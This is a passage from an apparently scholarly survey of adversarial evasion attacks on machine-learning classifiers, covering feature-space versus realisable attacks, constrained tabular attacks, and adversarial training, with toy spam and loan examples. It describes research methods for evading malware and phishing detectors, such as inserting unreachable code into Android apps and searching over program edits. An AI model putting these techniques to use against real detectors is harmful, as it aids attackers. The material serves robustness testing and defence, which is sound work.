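3. Every change in R is also in P, because Ω permits whatever valid objects can show.
4. So δ is in P and m_t(x + δ) < 0, which makes it a successful feature-space attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues argue by contradiction but use the same steps. Their statement also requires a best change δ*, although any change that evades is enough for the theorem. A best change may not exist, as when the toy score has no minimum.

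Theorem 1 implies that if no permitted feature change evades the classifier, no valid attack exists. If step 3 holds, a defender could therefore establish robustness without building any altered objects. Pierazzi and colleagues assume that it does, since they take Ω to follow from Γ and to be no stricter than Γ. In practice, testers often write Ω by hand, so it may not meet this assumption.

Suppose a tester assumes that a spammer can append one sentence about a meeting. The tester defines Ω so that the "meeting" count can rise by at most 1 and the other three counts stay fixed. The message "Free prize, free entry" has the vector (2, 1, 0, 0) and scores 7. One more "meeting" lowers the score to 5, which is still spam, so the tester concludes that no valid attack exists. But if the spammer appends "Lunch before the meeting or lunch after?", the vector becomes (2, 1, 1, 2) and the score falls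 to 3, so the message gets through. The tester missed this attack because Ω doesn't allow the "lunch" count to change, although a sentence about a meeting can also mention lunch.

The tester can fix this by letting the count of "lunch" rise by up to 2. But the new constraints also allow two uses of "lunch" without "meeting", and there may be no available sentence that produces this combination. Looser constraints make Theorem 1 safer to use, but they also increase the number of successful vectors that don't correspond to any real object.

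### A defence built on Theorem 1

Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, restate the theorem and derive the corollary that a detector robust to feature-space attacks is also robust to attacks with real programs. They therefore train their detector on altered feature vectors, which takes little enough computation to be practical for a dataset of 20 million samples.

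The corollary follows if the feature-space constraints admit every feature change that a valid change to a program can cause. However, the training attack uses a norm ball, which limits how far each of 2,381 features may move. The proof does not show that valid changes to a program stay inside that ball. A program's size, for example, can grow without affecting what the program does.

The other premise, that no feature-space attack succeeds, also fails for many inputs. Under attacks on feature vectors, the detector's accuracy on the larger dataset fell from 95.52% with no attack to 62.86% at a budget of 0.1 and 23.10% at 0.3. But it detected 99.9% of the altered programs in two test sets. This detection rate is good evidence about those particular attacks, but the corollary does not explain it.

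### When a feature-space attack is enough

Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. A valid attack on z exists if

- some change in P makes the margin negative, and
- for every δ in P, some valid sequence T satisfies φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The proof starts with the evading change from the first condition. By the second condition, a valid sequence produces exactly that change. The resulting object has the evading vector and therefore the target label.

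Pierazzi and colleagues give a more constructive proof. They assume that for any object, the attacker knows a valid way to change any single feature by any amount without changing the others. The attacker then corrects the features one at a time until the object's feature vector equals x + δ*. The final object has the same semantics as the original because their tests require each step to leave behaviour unchanged. The proof could fail if the tests only required behaviour to be similar enough, since ten small edits may each be acceptable but together change too much.

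Theorem 1 requires P to contain R, and Theorem 2 requires R to contain P. If both hold, the sets are equal, and a feature-space test gives the right answer for real objects unless the search fails. Images come close to this case because an attacker can set each pixel independently, though only to whole-number values.

For other objects, the second condition of Theorem 2 is much stricter than an attack requires, because the attacker needs only one evading vector in R. Suppose Ω lets "meeting" and "lunch" each rise by 1 independently, but the only sentence the spammer can add is "Lunch after the meeting?" He cannot add one word without the other, so the condition fails. Yet adding the sentence to "Free prize inside" lowers its score to 2, which is enough to evade the classifier.

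Pierazzi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They do not rely on one suitable transformation because the attacker may never discover it. Theorem 2 thus describes an ideal position for the attacker, who can turn any successful feature vector into a real object. An attack may still be possible when the theorem's condition fails.

Corollary 2.1 applies the theorem to part of the feature vector. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can search over those and keep the rest fixed. For example, a spammer who may append single words can raise the counts of "meeting" and "lunch" at will, even if the advertisement fixes the other two counts. Any evading vector he finds this way corresponds to a real message. If he finds none, he may still be able to evade the filter by rewording the offer, which the restricted search does not cover. The edits must also leave the fixed features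 unchanged. Biggio and colleagues had already warned that adding content to a PDF file may cause correlated changes in other features.

Both theorems treat φ as a function that maps each object to one vector. This assumption is questionable when the features come from running a program, because two runs of the same program may behave differently. *Tarallo* therefore measures the share of executions that evade the detector. A tester then has to decide whether one successful run is enough or the program must evade in most runs.

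### Why added constraints cannot improve the best attack

An attacker who wants the highest possible confidence looks for the lowest margin. If R lies inside P, then

min over δ in R of m_t(x + δ) ≥ min over δ in P of m_t(x + δ),

because removing options cannot lower a minimum. Suppose Ω permits one extra "meeting" and up to two extra lunches. The best permitted vector for "Free prize inside" scores 1. If the spammer may append only one sentence, either "See you at the meeting" or "Lunch after the meeting?", the best real message scores 2. The two minima can also be equal, when a valid object happens to have the best permitted vector.

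The inequality compares only the best attacks in each set, so a particular attack may get better or worse when its vector is turned into a real object. If the spammer plans to add only one "meeting", for a score of 3, accidentally adding "lunch" as well improves the attack, while accidentally adding "free" ruins it. Pierazzi and colleagues say that side effects can help or hurt an attack that barely crosses the boundary.

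A real attack may also beat a feature-space attack for two less obvious reasons. The constraints may have left out a side effect, as with "Free prize, free entry", where the best permitted score was 5 and the real message scored 3. Or the feature-space search may have missed the optimum, because gradient descent can stop where the score is flat, before reaching the highest confidence that Ω permits.

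### What a feature-space result shows

A tester who works only with vectors can draw the following conclusions about real objects:

| Result of the search | Further condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted vector evades | A valid object built from it also evades | A valid attack exists |
| A permitted vector evades | Nobody has built an object | A valid attack may or may not exist |
| A proof or exhaustive search rules out every permitted vector | P contains every change in R | No valid attack exists |
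| A proof or exhaustive search rules out every permitted vector | P may omit some changes in R | A valid attack may still exist |
| An incomplete search finds nothing | None | A valid attack may still exist |

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports evasion experiments that altered the standardised features of network records and treated every retained feature as changeable. On one dataset, with a budget of 0.50, the attack on a conventional tree-based classifier had an evasion rate of 64.7%, compared with 26.1% for random noise of the same size. The gap shows that the attack found directions in which the classifier is weak. The paper explicitly does not claim that each successful vector corresponds to traffic that someone could send.

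Some testers correct their feature vectors instead of building real objects. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* moves the changeable features of an attack record towards the average of harmless records, then projects the result into a plausible range. This eliminates negative byte counts, but values that are plausible individually may be impossible in combination. At full strength, the interpolation gives the changeable features of every attack record the same average values, and an average of many connections may not describe any single connection.

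*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, says that the work of Pierazzi and colleagues explains why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realisable ones. This is true if Ω admits every valid change and the feature-space search finds an attack whenever one exists. Otherwise, feature-space rates can underestimate realisable ones. The size of the error also has to be measured by experiment. *PAD* reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably reduce an attack's success.

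### Searching without an inverse

Since φ has no usable inverse for programs and many other objects, an attacker needs another way to find a valid object that exploits the classifier's weaknesses. Pierazzi and colleagues divide the methods into gradient-driven, problem-driven and hybrid searches.

A gradient-driven search uses the gradient to decide which features to change and an approximate inverse to find edits that change them. The spammer could prepare a catalogue of sentences, record the word counts of each, and append the sentence that lowers the score most. The counts cover every word in a sentence, so the spammer accounts for side effects when choosing.

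Pierazzi and colleagues did much the same with additions to Android apps. They measured the features of each candidate addition in advance and discarded those whose side effects outweighed the benefit. For each target app, they counted only the features it lacked, then selected additions greedily until the predicted feature vector evaded the detector. They built the altered app only after this search, then checked it because an addition may have different side effects in a new app. The search took almost no time, while the modification usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000.

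A problem-driven search edits the real object, observes the classifier's response and uses it to choose further edits. It needs no inverse and no gradient, so it suits an attacker with black-box access. The simplest version, hill climbing, keeps whichever single edit lowers the score most. Quiring and colleagues rejected it because a single edit often has no effect on the score. For example, if a filter subtracts 3 points only when a message contains both "meeting" and "lunch", adding either word alone doesn't change the score, so hill climbing would add neither.

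They used Monte-Carlo tree search instead, a method known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a version of the source code, and each branch is one of 36 kinds of edit. The search repeats four steps:

1. It selects a node that has scored well or received little attention so far.
2. It tries several random sequences of up to five edits from that node and submits the results to the classifier.
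3. It adds the new versions to the tree.
4. It passes their scores back up to the root, so that each node records how well the versions below it have done.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack keeps the first edit with the best average score and starts again from there. Because it examines sequences of edits, it can find two edits that work only together. Given two samples of a chosen programmer's code, the same method could imitate that programmer in 77% of attempts against one classifier and 81% against the other.

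Hybrid searches combine gradient-driven and problem-driven guidance. One text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues tabulate uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the classifier, then tries replacements for them. Without access to gradients, it finds those words by deleting each word in turn and checking how the score changes. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), on classifiers that compare pieces of compiled code, likewise associates gradient guidance with white-box access and gradient-free search with black-box access. But an attacker with full access may still prefer a problem-driven search when the gradient is a poor guide to real edits.

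An attacker who knows how each edit changes the features can also choose edits without using gradients. *REPLICANT* uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to learn a general policy for choosing among additions whose effects on the features are known. The attacker can then apply the policy to many programs instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, also use reinforcement learning and contrast it with projection. A projected attack leaves the set of valid objects and has to be brought back into it, whereas their agent makes only changes that keep the object valid. Their approach is slow because the detector reads reports of what a program does during a 150-second run. They estimated that producing a new report after every edit would make a full training session last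 about seven years.

They therefore edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, and allowed only changes that an altered program could cause. For example, if an edit renames a file, the new name must replace the old one throughout the report. This is a feature-space search with P restricted to match R as closely as possible. It suits defenders particularly well, because they need realistic vectors for training but not working malware. Its validity depends on whether the editing rules are correct, which the researchers checked by hand.

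A successful search over real objects demonstrates an attack, provided that the object it finds passes the validity tests. A failed search is harder to interpret. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that if the detector catches every valid variant of a malicious program, no algorithm can find an evasion. But an attacker whose search fails cannot tell whether no evasion exists or the search was too weak.

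Tsingenopoulos and colleagues express the distinction as a theorem: a classifier is robust with probability p to a stated set of transformations if and only if the best policy has an expected reward of 1 − p. The reward is 1 for an evasion and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of evasion. A trained agent may fall short of the best policy. If it evades the classifier on 5% of inputs, the tester has shown that p is at most 95%, and a better agent could lower that bound.

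## Testing with feature vectors alone

Many classifiers take a table row as input, which may describe a loan application, a network connection or a web page. A tester often has only the table. For example, *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for attacking classifiers of tabular data, used a public phishing dataset that came without the original web pages or the code that extracted their features.

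Working on vectors also saves time. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, against a malware classifier, projected gradient descent altered a feature vector in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits the program itself took 45.3 seconds. For text the gap was much smaller, 0.15 seconds against 0.7. Building the editing tool also takes expert work in every new field.

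Testing a classifier with feature vectors alone requires rules for distinguishing vectors that real objects could produce from those they could not, and the accuracy of these rules limits how reliable the test can be.

### The rules for a loan record

Suppose a lender's toy classifier predicts which borrowers will default on an interest-free loan. Each record has an amount, a term in months and a monthly instalment. The classifier refuses the loan if

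r = instalment + 2·term

is greater than 105. An applicant who will default whatever the terms asks for $1,200 over 12 months, at $100 a month. The score is 124, so the lender refuses.

Four kinds of rules limit how the applicant can change this record:

- Ranges: the lender offers terms from 6 to 24 months.
- Types: the term is a whole number of months.
- Immutable fields: the applicant needs the full $1,200, so the amount stays the same.
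- Dependencies between columns: the term times the instalment equals the amount.

If the tester forgets the dependency, the attack can lower the instalment to $50. The score falls to 74 and the lender approves, but twelve payments of $50 repay only $600, so no such loan exists. With the dependency in place, the attack can still succeed by extending the term to 20 months, which gives an instalment of $60 and a score of 100.

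A rule can also be too strict. Suppose all past loans in the table ran for 12 or 15 months, and the tester concludes that 15 is the maximum. The lowest score within that limit is 110, so the test finds no attack and misses the 20-month loan.

Testers have to specify immutable fields separately, because a table of past loans shows which records occur, not which changes a particular attacker can make. A loan of $600 over 12 months at $50 a month is a consistent record, and the lender would approve it, but this applicant needs $1,200, so the amount has to stay fixed. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an early study of network data, therefore combined rules extracted from a dataset with limits on the adversary. CaFA has rules for types, ranges and dependencies but no list of immutable fields, so a tester who uses it has to add one.

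### Learning the rules from data

Ranges and types usually follow from how the developers defined the features. Dependencies are harder to list, and a tester who doesn't know the field may try to learn them from past records.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that some record breaks. For example, two yes-or-no fields might record whether an application has a co-signer and whether it states the co-signer's income. Each of the four possible rules forbids one combination of values. An application with neither entry breaks one rule and an application with both breaks another, so the algorithm deletes those two. The remaining rules forbid a co-signer without a stated income and a stated income without a co-signer.

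The method needs no examples of impossible records, which datasets rarely contain. But a single form that names a co-signer and mistakenly leaves the income blank permanently removes a correct rule. The number of possible rules also grows exponentially with the number of fields. Sheatsley and colleagues showed that learning rules that admit only genuine records amounts to memorising the training data. They therefore used the loosest rules the method can learn, which leave the attacker the most freedom.

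CaFA uses rules from database research called denial constraints. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once. One for the loan table is

not (x.amount = x′.amount and x.term < x′.term and x.instalment < x′.instalment).

Of two loans for the same amount, the one with the shorter term cannot have the lower instalment. To check an altered record x, CaFA compares it with a past record x′. If x′ is a loan of $1,200 over 15 months at $80 a month, this constraint rejects 12 months at $50 and correctly admits 20 months at $60. It also admits 12 months at $80, which repays only $960 of the $1,200 and scores 104, low enough for approval. Rejecting that record requires another rule or a comparison with another past loan.

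A mining program called FastADC searches the training data for such constraints. CaFA accepts a constraint even if up to 1% of the data violate it, so one malformed record does not rule out a useful constraint. In principle, every constraint applies to every pairing of the altered record with a training record, but checking them all would take too long. CaFA therefore ranks the constraints, favouring those that are short, well supported by the data and seldom violated. It keeps the best ones, each with only the training records that fit it best. Most of the experiments used 5,000 constraints with one training record each.

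To save time, the researchers limited the miner to comparing values of the same field in two records. The miner can therefore find that instalments fall as terms rise, but it cannot express the rule that the term times the instalment equals the amount.

### Soundness and completeness

Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules T by two properties. Let X be the set of vectors that genuine records can have, and write x ⊨ T if x satisfies every rule in T.

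- T is complete if x ∈ X implies x ⊨ T, so that the rules admit every genuine record.
- T is sound if x ⊨ T implies x ∈ X, so that the rules admit nothing else.

Without the dependency, the loan rules are unsound. With a maximum term of 15 months, they are incomplete. Theorem 1 depends on completeness.

Nobody can list X, so both properties have to be estimated. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of held-out test records that satisfy the mined rules. For soundness, they start with a few handwritten "golden" rules. They take test records that satisfy the mined rules and randomly change a value in each so that it breaks one golden rule. The soundness estimate is the share of these altered records that the mined rules reject.

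They did this with 1,500 records of bank clients and four golden rules:

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Adding rules increases soundness and reduces completeness. The largest set catches every broken record but rejects six out of seven genuine clients. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 rules because it had the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. This score treats both errors as equally bad, which may not suit a tester who wants to rule out attacks. That tester needs completeness most, and the 5,000-rule set rejects almost 12% of genuine clients.

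The estimates are also flawed because some golden rules exclude people who could exist. One rule requires students to be single and no older than 35, although 0.2% of the clients in the dataset break it. Another requires administrative workers to have a secondary education. Every client in the data complies, but an administrator with a degree is surely possible. The soundness estimate therefore counts some of the mined rules' rejections as correct even though the people rejected could exist.

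The completeness estimate has the opposite problem. In the loan example, a maximum term of 15 months would score 100%, since no past loan ran longer. Test records show how well the rules fit ordinary applicants, but an attacker may deliberately choose terms that nobody has asked for. Similarly, a search that exploits gaps in the rules will find more of them than random changes do.

### How CaFA alters and repairs a record

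CaFA first looks for a change that fools the classifier while respecting types and ranges. It adapts projected gradient descent to tables, and each iteration has four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves each numerical field in the direction that raises the loss. The step is proportional to the field's range, so that an income and a number of children change at comparable rates.
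2. It rounds whole-number fields. For a field with categories, it adds up the gradients from all iterations so far and switches to the category with the largest total.
3. It moves any value that has left its permitted range back inside, and keeps each numerical field within 1/30 of its range from the original.
4. It stops if the classifier now gives the wrong label.

An optional extension then reduces the number of altered fields. It estimates how much each field's change contributed to the attack, restores and freezes the least important field, and runs the search again. It continues until the attack fails or 30 rounds have passed.

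The altered record may still break the mined rules. CaFA passes it to a logic solver, which holds most fields fixed and looks for values of the others that satisfy every rule. CaFA frees the least constrained fields first and uses a binary search to find the fewest free fields that allow a repair, up to half of all fields.

A repair can undo the attack. The impossible loan has a term of 12 months and an instalment of $50, with the amount fixed at $1,200. If the solver frees the term, the only solution is 24 months, and the loan is still approved with a score of 98. If it frees the instalment, the only solution is $100, which restores the original loan. Both repairs satisfy the rules, so CaFA tries to preserve the wrong label by freeing as few fields as possible.

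Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the system on neural networks that recognise phishing pages, predict whether a bank client will buy a service, and predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. They counted an attack as feasible if the record satisfied the mined constraints. The table compares the full system, including the extension, with ordinary projected gradient descent:

| Dataset | Ordinary attack: wrong label | Ordinary attack: wrong label and feasible | CaFA: wrong label | CaFA: wrong label and feasible | Fields CaFA changed |
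|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | 63.5% | 58.5% | 3.1 of 10 |
| Bank | 100% | 4.9% | 44.7% | 27.3% | 4.1 of 11 |
| Income | 100% | 3.5% | 65.2% | 32.4% | 3.2 of 13 |

The ordinary attack always fools the classifier but almost never produces a feasible record. Before the repair, CaFA fooled the phishing classifier on 94% of records, but only 47% both fooled it and satisfied the rules. The repair caused the classifier to label many records correctly again, but still raised the share that met both conditions to 58.5%.

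CaFA measures an attack's cost by the number of fields changed and the size of each change, rather than in money. Without the extension, the feasible rate on the phishing data was higher, at 67.0%, but the attack changed 5.5 fields on average. Changing fewer fields also made more of the records feasible when the attack had no access to the mined rules, presumably because relations between untouched fields stay intact.

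### How far the rules decide the result

On the bank data, the feasible success rate against the same classifier was about 78% with a poor set of constraints and about 30% with a much better one. A feasible success rate therefore means little without the constraints used and an estimate of their quality.

The strength of the search matters just as much. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the vectors from standard attacks broke their learned rules, and that in one experiment enforcing the rules restored the model's accuracy by 34%. They concluded that domains with such rules are naturally more robust than images. But on the phishing data, their attacks had a feasible success rate of at most 60%, while CaFA reached 87.6% with rules learned in the same way, so much of the apparent robustness came from a weak attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute CaFA's improvement mainly to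 step sizes that suit each field and to repairs that change fewer fields.

Satisfying the rules does not guarantee that someone can build the object. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages that their classifier detected, and used the altered vectors as recipes for editing the pages by hand. The best variants of their attack produced working, undetected pages in up to about 55% of cases. Adding the mined constraints did not improve on the variant that only kept the number of changed fields small.

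They found that the miner had learned coarse relations, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtler ones between the shares of different types of links on a page. Some of these involve the sum of two columns, which the restricted comparisons cannot express. Eleven pages are too few to show that mined constraints never help, but the result is a reason not to assume that an example is feasible because it satisfies the constraints.

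### Building the rules into the search

CaFA repairs a record after the attack has altered it. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, enforce the rules during the search instead. They write them as inequalities g(x) ≤ b, where g is differentiable, and look for the smallest change δ that satisfies them and flips the label:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y·f(x + δ) < 0.

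Here the true label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier's label is the sign of f. The search adds a penalty for every broken rule and another if the label has not flipped. It periodically increases the penalties for the conditions that still fail, so that they have more influence on the direction of the next step. In the loan example, the gradient of the penalty would push the term up whenever the search lowered the instalment. Type rules fit this approach less well, since requiring a whole number of months gives the search no useful gradient.

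On real loan data with known rules, the new method succeeded on 45.2% of records in 300 iterations. An evolutionary search called MoEvA2 succeeded on 19.4%, and projected gradient descent, which ignored the rules, never succeeded. This comparison underestimated the attacker. When the researchers allowed 625 iterations and gave MoEvA2 a larger population of candidates, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% and the new method on 56.6%, although each step of MoEvA2 took about six times as long.

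Nishad and colleagues also tried to find a single change that works on every record, which would save the attacker from computing a new one each time. It succeeded on 75.4% of unseen records of medical device traffic, but on only 2.9% of unseen loan records.

Linear algebra can recover some missing rules from the data. If the columns of a table are linearly dependent, some vector c satisfies xᵀc ≈ 0 for all normal records x. An altered record must then keep xᵀc below the mean for normal training records plus one standard deviation. Unless the table stores logarithms, the method cannot discover that a loan's term times its instalment equals its amount, because a product of two fields is not linear.

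The researchers used only this learned rule for two water plants. To support it, they showed that the product averaged 0.01 for normal readings from the treatment plant and 0.17 for anomalous ones. But anomalous readings come from a real plant too, so the rule describes usual operation and may exclude states that can occur. The rule is better treated as a second detector that the attacker must also evade. For the loan data, the product averaged 0.0033 for both classes, and the researchers relied on known rules.

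### Does training on vectors protect against real attacks?

Defenders can also train on altered feature vectors, as Doan and colleagues did with their malware detector. Whether the trained classifier resists real adversarial objects depends on which vectors the defender generates.

Suppose the lender adds impossible records to the loan classifier's training data, such as $1,200 over 12 months in instalments of $50, and labels them as defaults. The new classifier may learn to refuse short loans with low instalments, which no applicant can request, but still approve the 20-month loan.

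*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) compares two families of detectors for malicious PDF files. Training on feature-space attacks had limited effect for detectors that examine a file's structure, but was effective for detectors that examine its content. Both became significantly more robust when the feature-space attack had to leave "conserved" features unchanged, meaning those that an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the file's malicious function. These features are thus immutable fields, and fixing a few of them did much to close the gap between vectors and files. Feature-space training also protected against a variety of real attacks, while detectors hardened against one particular real attack generalised less well.

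Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question in three fields, using seven datasets. In each field, they trained one classifier on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little computation and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack, then tested both against the realistic attack. For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. For botnet detection, it changed traffic features while following the rules of network traffic. For Windows malware, it modified the program files.

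Training on examples that ignored the domain's rules protected the botnet detector effectively, but it was of limited use for text and did not help the malware detector. Generating more of these examples did not remove the shortfall. The realistic botnet attack also worked on feature vectors, so the experiment shows that training without the rules can protect against attacks that obey them, but it does not show protection against traffic that someone actually sent.

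To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the two kinds of attack move an input. They measured whether the changes point in similar directions, and how far they go. For the distance, they defined the aggressiveness of an attack as

D(x, x′) / D(x, xₙₙ),

where x′ is the altered input and xₙₙ is the nearest unaltered input that belongs to the target class and that the classifier labels correctly. A value of 1 means that the attack moves the input as far as its nearest genuine neighbour in the other class. Dividing by this distance makes values from different fields comparable. In the text and botnet experiments, the cheap attacks moved inputs in directions similar to the realistic ones and about as far. In the malware experiment, they went in different directions and much less far. Three fields are too few to establish a law, but the pattern agrees with the loan example,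 in which the impossible record lowers one field and the real attack has to change two.

### Training on changes that real objects allow

If the direction of the changes is what matters, realistic changes such as the report edits of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues should make better training data. Their dataset had 26,200 Windows programs, including malware from three families. In each of 15 rounds, the attacking agent produced altered reports, and the researchers retrained the detector on these and the originals. They then trained a new agent from scratch and tested it on held-out programs.

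With up to 1,000 changes to a report, the new agent evaded the original detector in 73.8% of cases. Conventional training with gradient-based examples barely lowered the rate, to 72.2%. Training on the earlier agent's reports lowered it to 0%, or to 1.6% when the new agent could make 2,000 changes. Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%. These limits were generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. But the new agent could make the same kinds of changes as the one used in training, so the test does not show how well the detector would work against other kinds.

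*REPLICANT* compares two ways of choosing among the same valid additions to Android apps. The experiments ran on vectors, without rebuilding each app. One group of detectors trained against the paper's learning agent, the other against the greedy search of Pierazzi and colleagues. After 15 rounds, the average success rates over seven detectors were:

| Attack used in training | Success of the learning agent | Success of the greedy search |
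|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy search | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both attacks used in training followed the rules, so realism alone does not explain the difference. The paper attributes it to variety, because the greedy search keeps reusing a small group of additions while the agent tries many combinations as it learns. The averages also hide large differences between detectors. Even after one detector was trained against the agent, the greedy search still evaded it in 51.2% of cases.

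Training against the agent lowered the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on unaltered apps from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of testing. Over three years, all the detectors got worse as new apps came to differ from the training data, but the average score was slightly higher with the training than without it, at 29.5% against 26.7%.

A further experiment limited both sides to half of the additions during training. The agent's success rate against the hardened detectors was 8.7%, but it rose to 91.3% when the researchers gave the agent the remaining additions. The defender had trained on realistic changes, but on too few of them. As with the maximum term of 15 months, the rules allowed only changes that the defender already knew about.

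According to these studies, the changes used in training have to resemble the attacker's. How much effort that takes depends on the field and the features. Vectors from a general attack were good enough for botnet traffic and for the content of PDF files. For PDF structure, marking the conserved features helped. For Windows malware, the easily generated vectors had little or no value in either study.

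A defender can check whether training on directly altered feature vectors is likely to help without producing a full set of realistic examples. The defender takes a small sample of real altered objects and compares their feature vectors with the directly altered ones, looking at the direction and aggressiveness of the changes. If the two sets differ clearly, producing more directly altered vectors is unlikely to help. If they are similar, the defender can train on those vectors and keep some of the real objects aside to test the result.

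## Checking that a modified program still works

Editing a real program produces a real file, but the file may no longer work. Counting broken programs as successful evasions overstates the danger, because a program that crashes on opening is useless to an attacker. No method can fully check functionality for every program, so testers rely on changes designed to preserve behaviour, proofs about restricted kinds of change, or trial runs.

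Consider an online shop that charges $5 for delivery on orders under $50:

charge(total) = 5 if total < 50, and 0 otherwise.

A programmer may want to rewrite this function without changing what any customer pays. The three approaches give different degrees of assurance that the new version charges every customer the same amount as before.

### Why no general check exists

Suppose there were a checker that took any two programs and always answered correctly whether they behave alike on every input. Anyone could use it to find out whether an arbitrary program A ever finishes:

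1. Write a new function that runs A, ignores its result, and then returns charge(total).
2. If A finishes, the new function behaves exactly like charge. If A runs forever, the new function never returns anything.
3. Ask the checker whether the new function and charge behave alike. The answer is yes if A finishes and no if it does not.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes, so the checker cannot exist.

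Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result. In terms of programs, it states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Examples of such properties are "returns 5 for an order of $20" and "behaves like charge". The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a loop, which are easy to check.

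The theorem rules out a single procedure that handles every program, but it is still possible to prove that particular programs are equivalent. If all orders are in whole dollars, "total < 50" and "total ≤ 49" are true for exactly the same orders, so the programmer can safely replace one with the other. If an order can cost $49.50, the replacement is wrong, because the original function charges $5 and the new one charges nothing. For whole-dollar orders from $0 to $999, running both versions on all 1,000 inputs and getting the same results would also prove them equivalent.

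A checker can also be allowed to return "don't know". It can then accept only the changes it can prove safe, though it will reject some harmless ones. Attackers and testers have a further advantage because they choose the changes and can use only kinds they understand.

### Preserving behaviour by construction

A programmer could add a line to the `charge` function to store the date in a variable that nothing else uses. The function would still return the same amounts, and no test is needed to show this. The same reasoning covers every program in which nothing reads the new variable.

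Pierazzi and colleagues relied on such an argument in an experiment on Android malware. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware, and trained two detectors on two thirds of them. DREBIN is a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. In the remaining third of the data, DREBIN caught 5,330 malicious apps and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, and the attack started from these apps.

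The attack added code from harmless apps and placed it behind conditions that are never true. The original code stayed in place and the added code never ran, so Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that the app would execute as before. They also excluded additions that could affect behaviour in other ways, such as a declaration that the app opens PDF files. A user who then chose the app to open a PDF would start the added code.

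The conclusion depends on assumptions about the conditions and the tools. The attack generated its conditions at random in a way that makes a true one extremely unlikely, and none was true in 100 million trials. The tool that inserted the code was less dependable. It finished without errors for the following shares of apps:

| Detector | Attack that barely crosses the threshold | High-confidence attack |
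|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The reported 100% success rate covers only these apps. If every tool failure counts as a failed attack, the success rates are the percentages in the table. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, not to the method, but the tool failed more often when the attack had to add more to an app.

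### Proofs about kinds of change

An argument by construction is usually informal. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) formally describes what a change to a program preserves. It represents a running program as a sequence of states, called a trace. Each state consists of the next command and a context, which holds the current values in memory. Let α(σ) be the sequence of contexts in a trace σ. The notation s ⪯ t means that deleting zero or more entries from the sequence t leaves s.

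A change O is conservative if, for every trace σ of the original program P, the changed program O(P) has a trace δ with

α(σ) ⪯ α(δ).

A change to a program is conservative if memory still goes through all its original states in the same order, though it may go through other states in between. Suppose a program computes a bill with two commands, "total := 30" and "total := total + 5". If total starts at 0, its values are 0, 30, 35. Adding 3 and then subtracting it between the two commands gives 0, 30, 33, 30, 35. Deleting the 33 and the 30 after it leaves the original sequence, so the change is conservative.

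Dalla Preda and colleagues list several kinds of conservative change, including inserting commands with no net effect and rearranging code while using jumps to keep the order of execution. They also prove that applying one conservative change after another is itself conservative, because ⪯ is transitive. Proving that each kind of change is conservative therefore proves it for any combination of them.

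The definition is too lenient for a test of functionality. Adding the command "total := 0" at the end of the billing program gives the sequence 0, 30, 35, 0. This still contains the original sequence, so the change is conservative, but every customer's bill is now zero. The definition suits Dalla Preda and colleagues, who wanted to recognise malicious behaviour inside a larger program. A functionality test must also check that the final results are correct.

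In other cases the definition is too strict. For example, if a and b both start at 0, the commands "a := 1" and "b := 2" give (a, b) the values (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2). Swapping the commands is harmless, but it gives (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2), which lacks (1, 0). Dalla Preda and colleagues therefore also allow a comparison restricted to "interesting states", such as those in which a program uses the network. The two versions above agree if only the first and last states are compared, so even a formal proof depends on someone's decision about which behaviour counts. Renaming variables is also harmless but fails the strict definition, so Dalla Preda and colleagues give the variables standard names before comparing programs.

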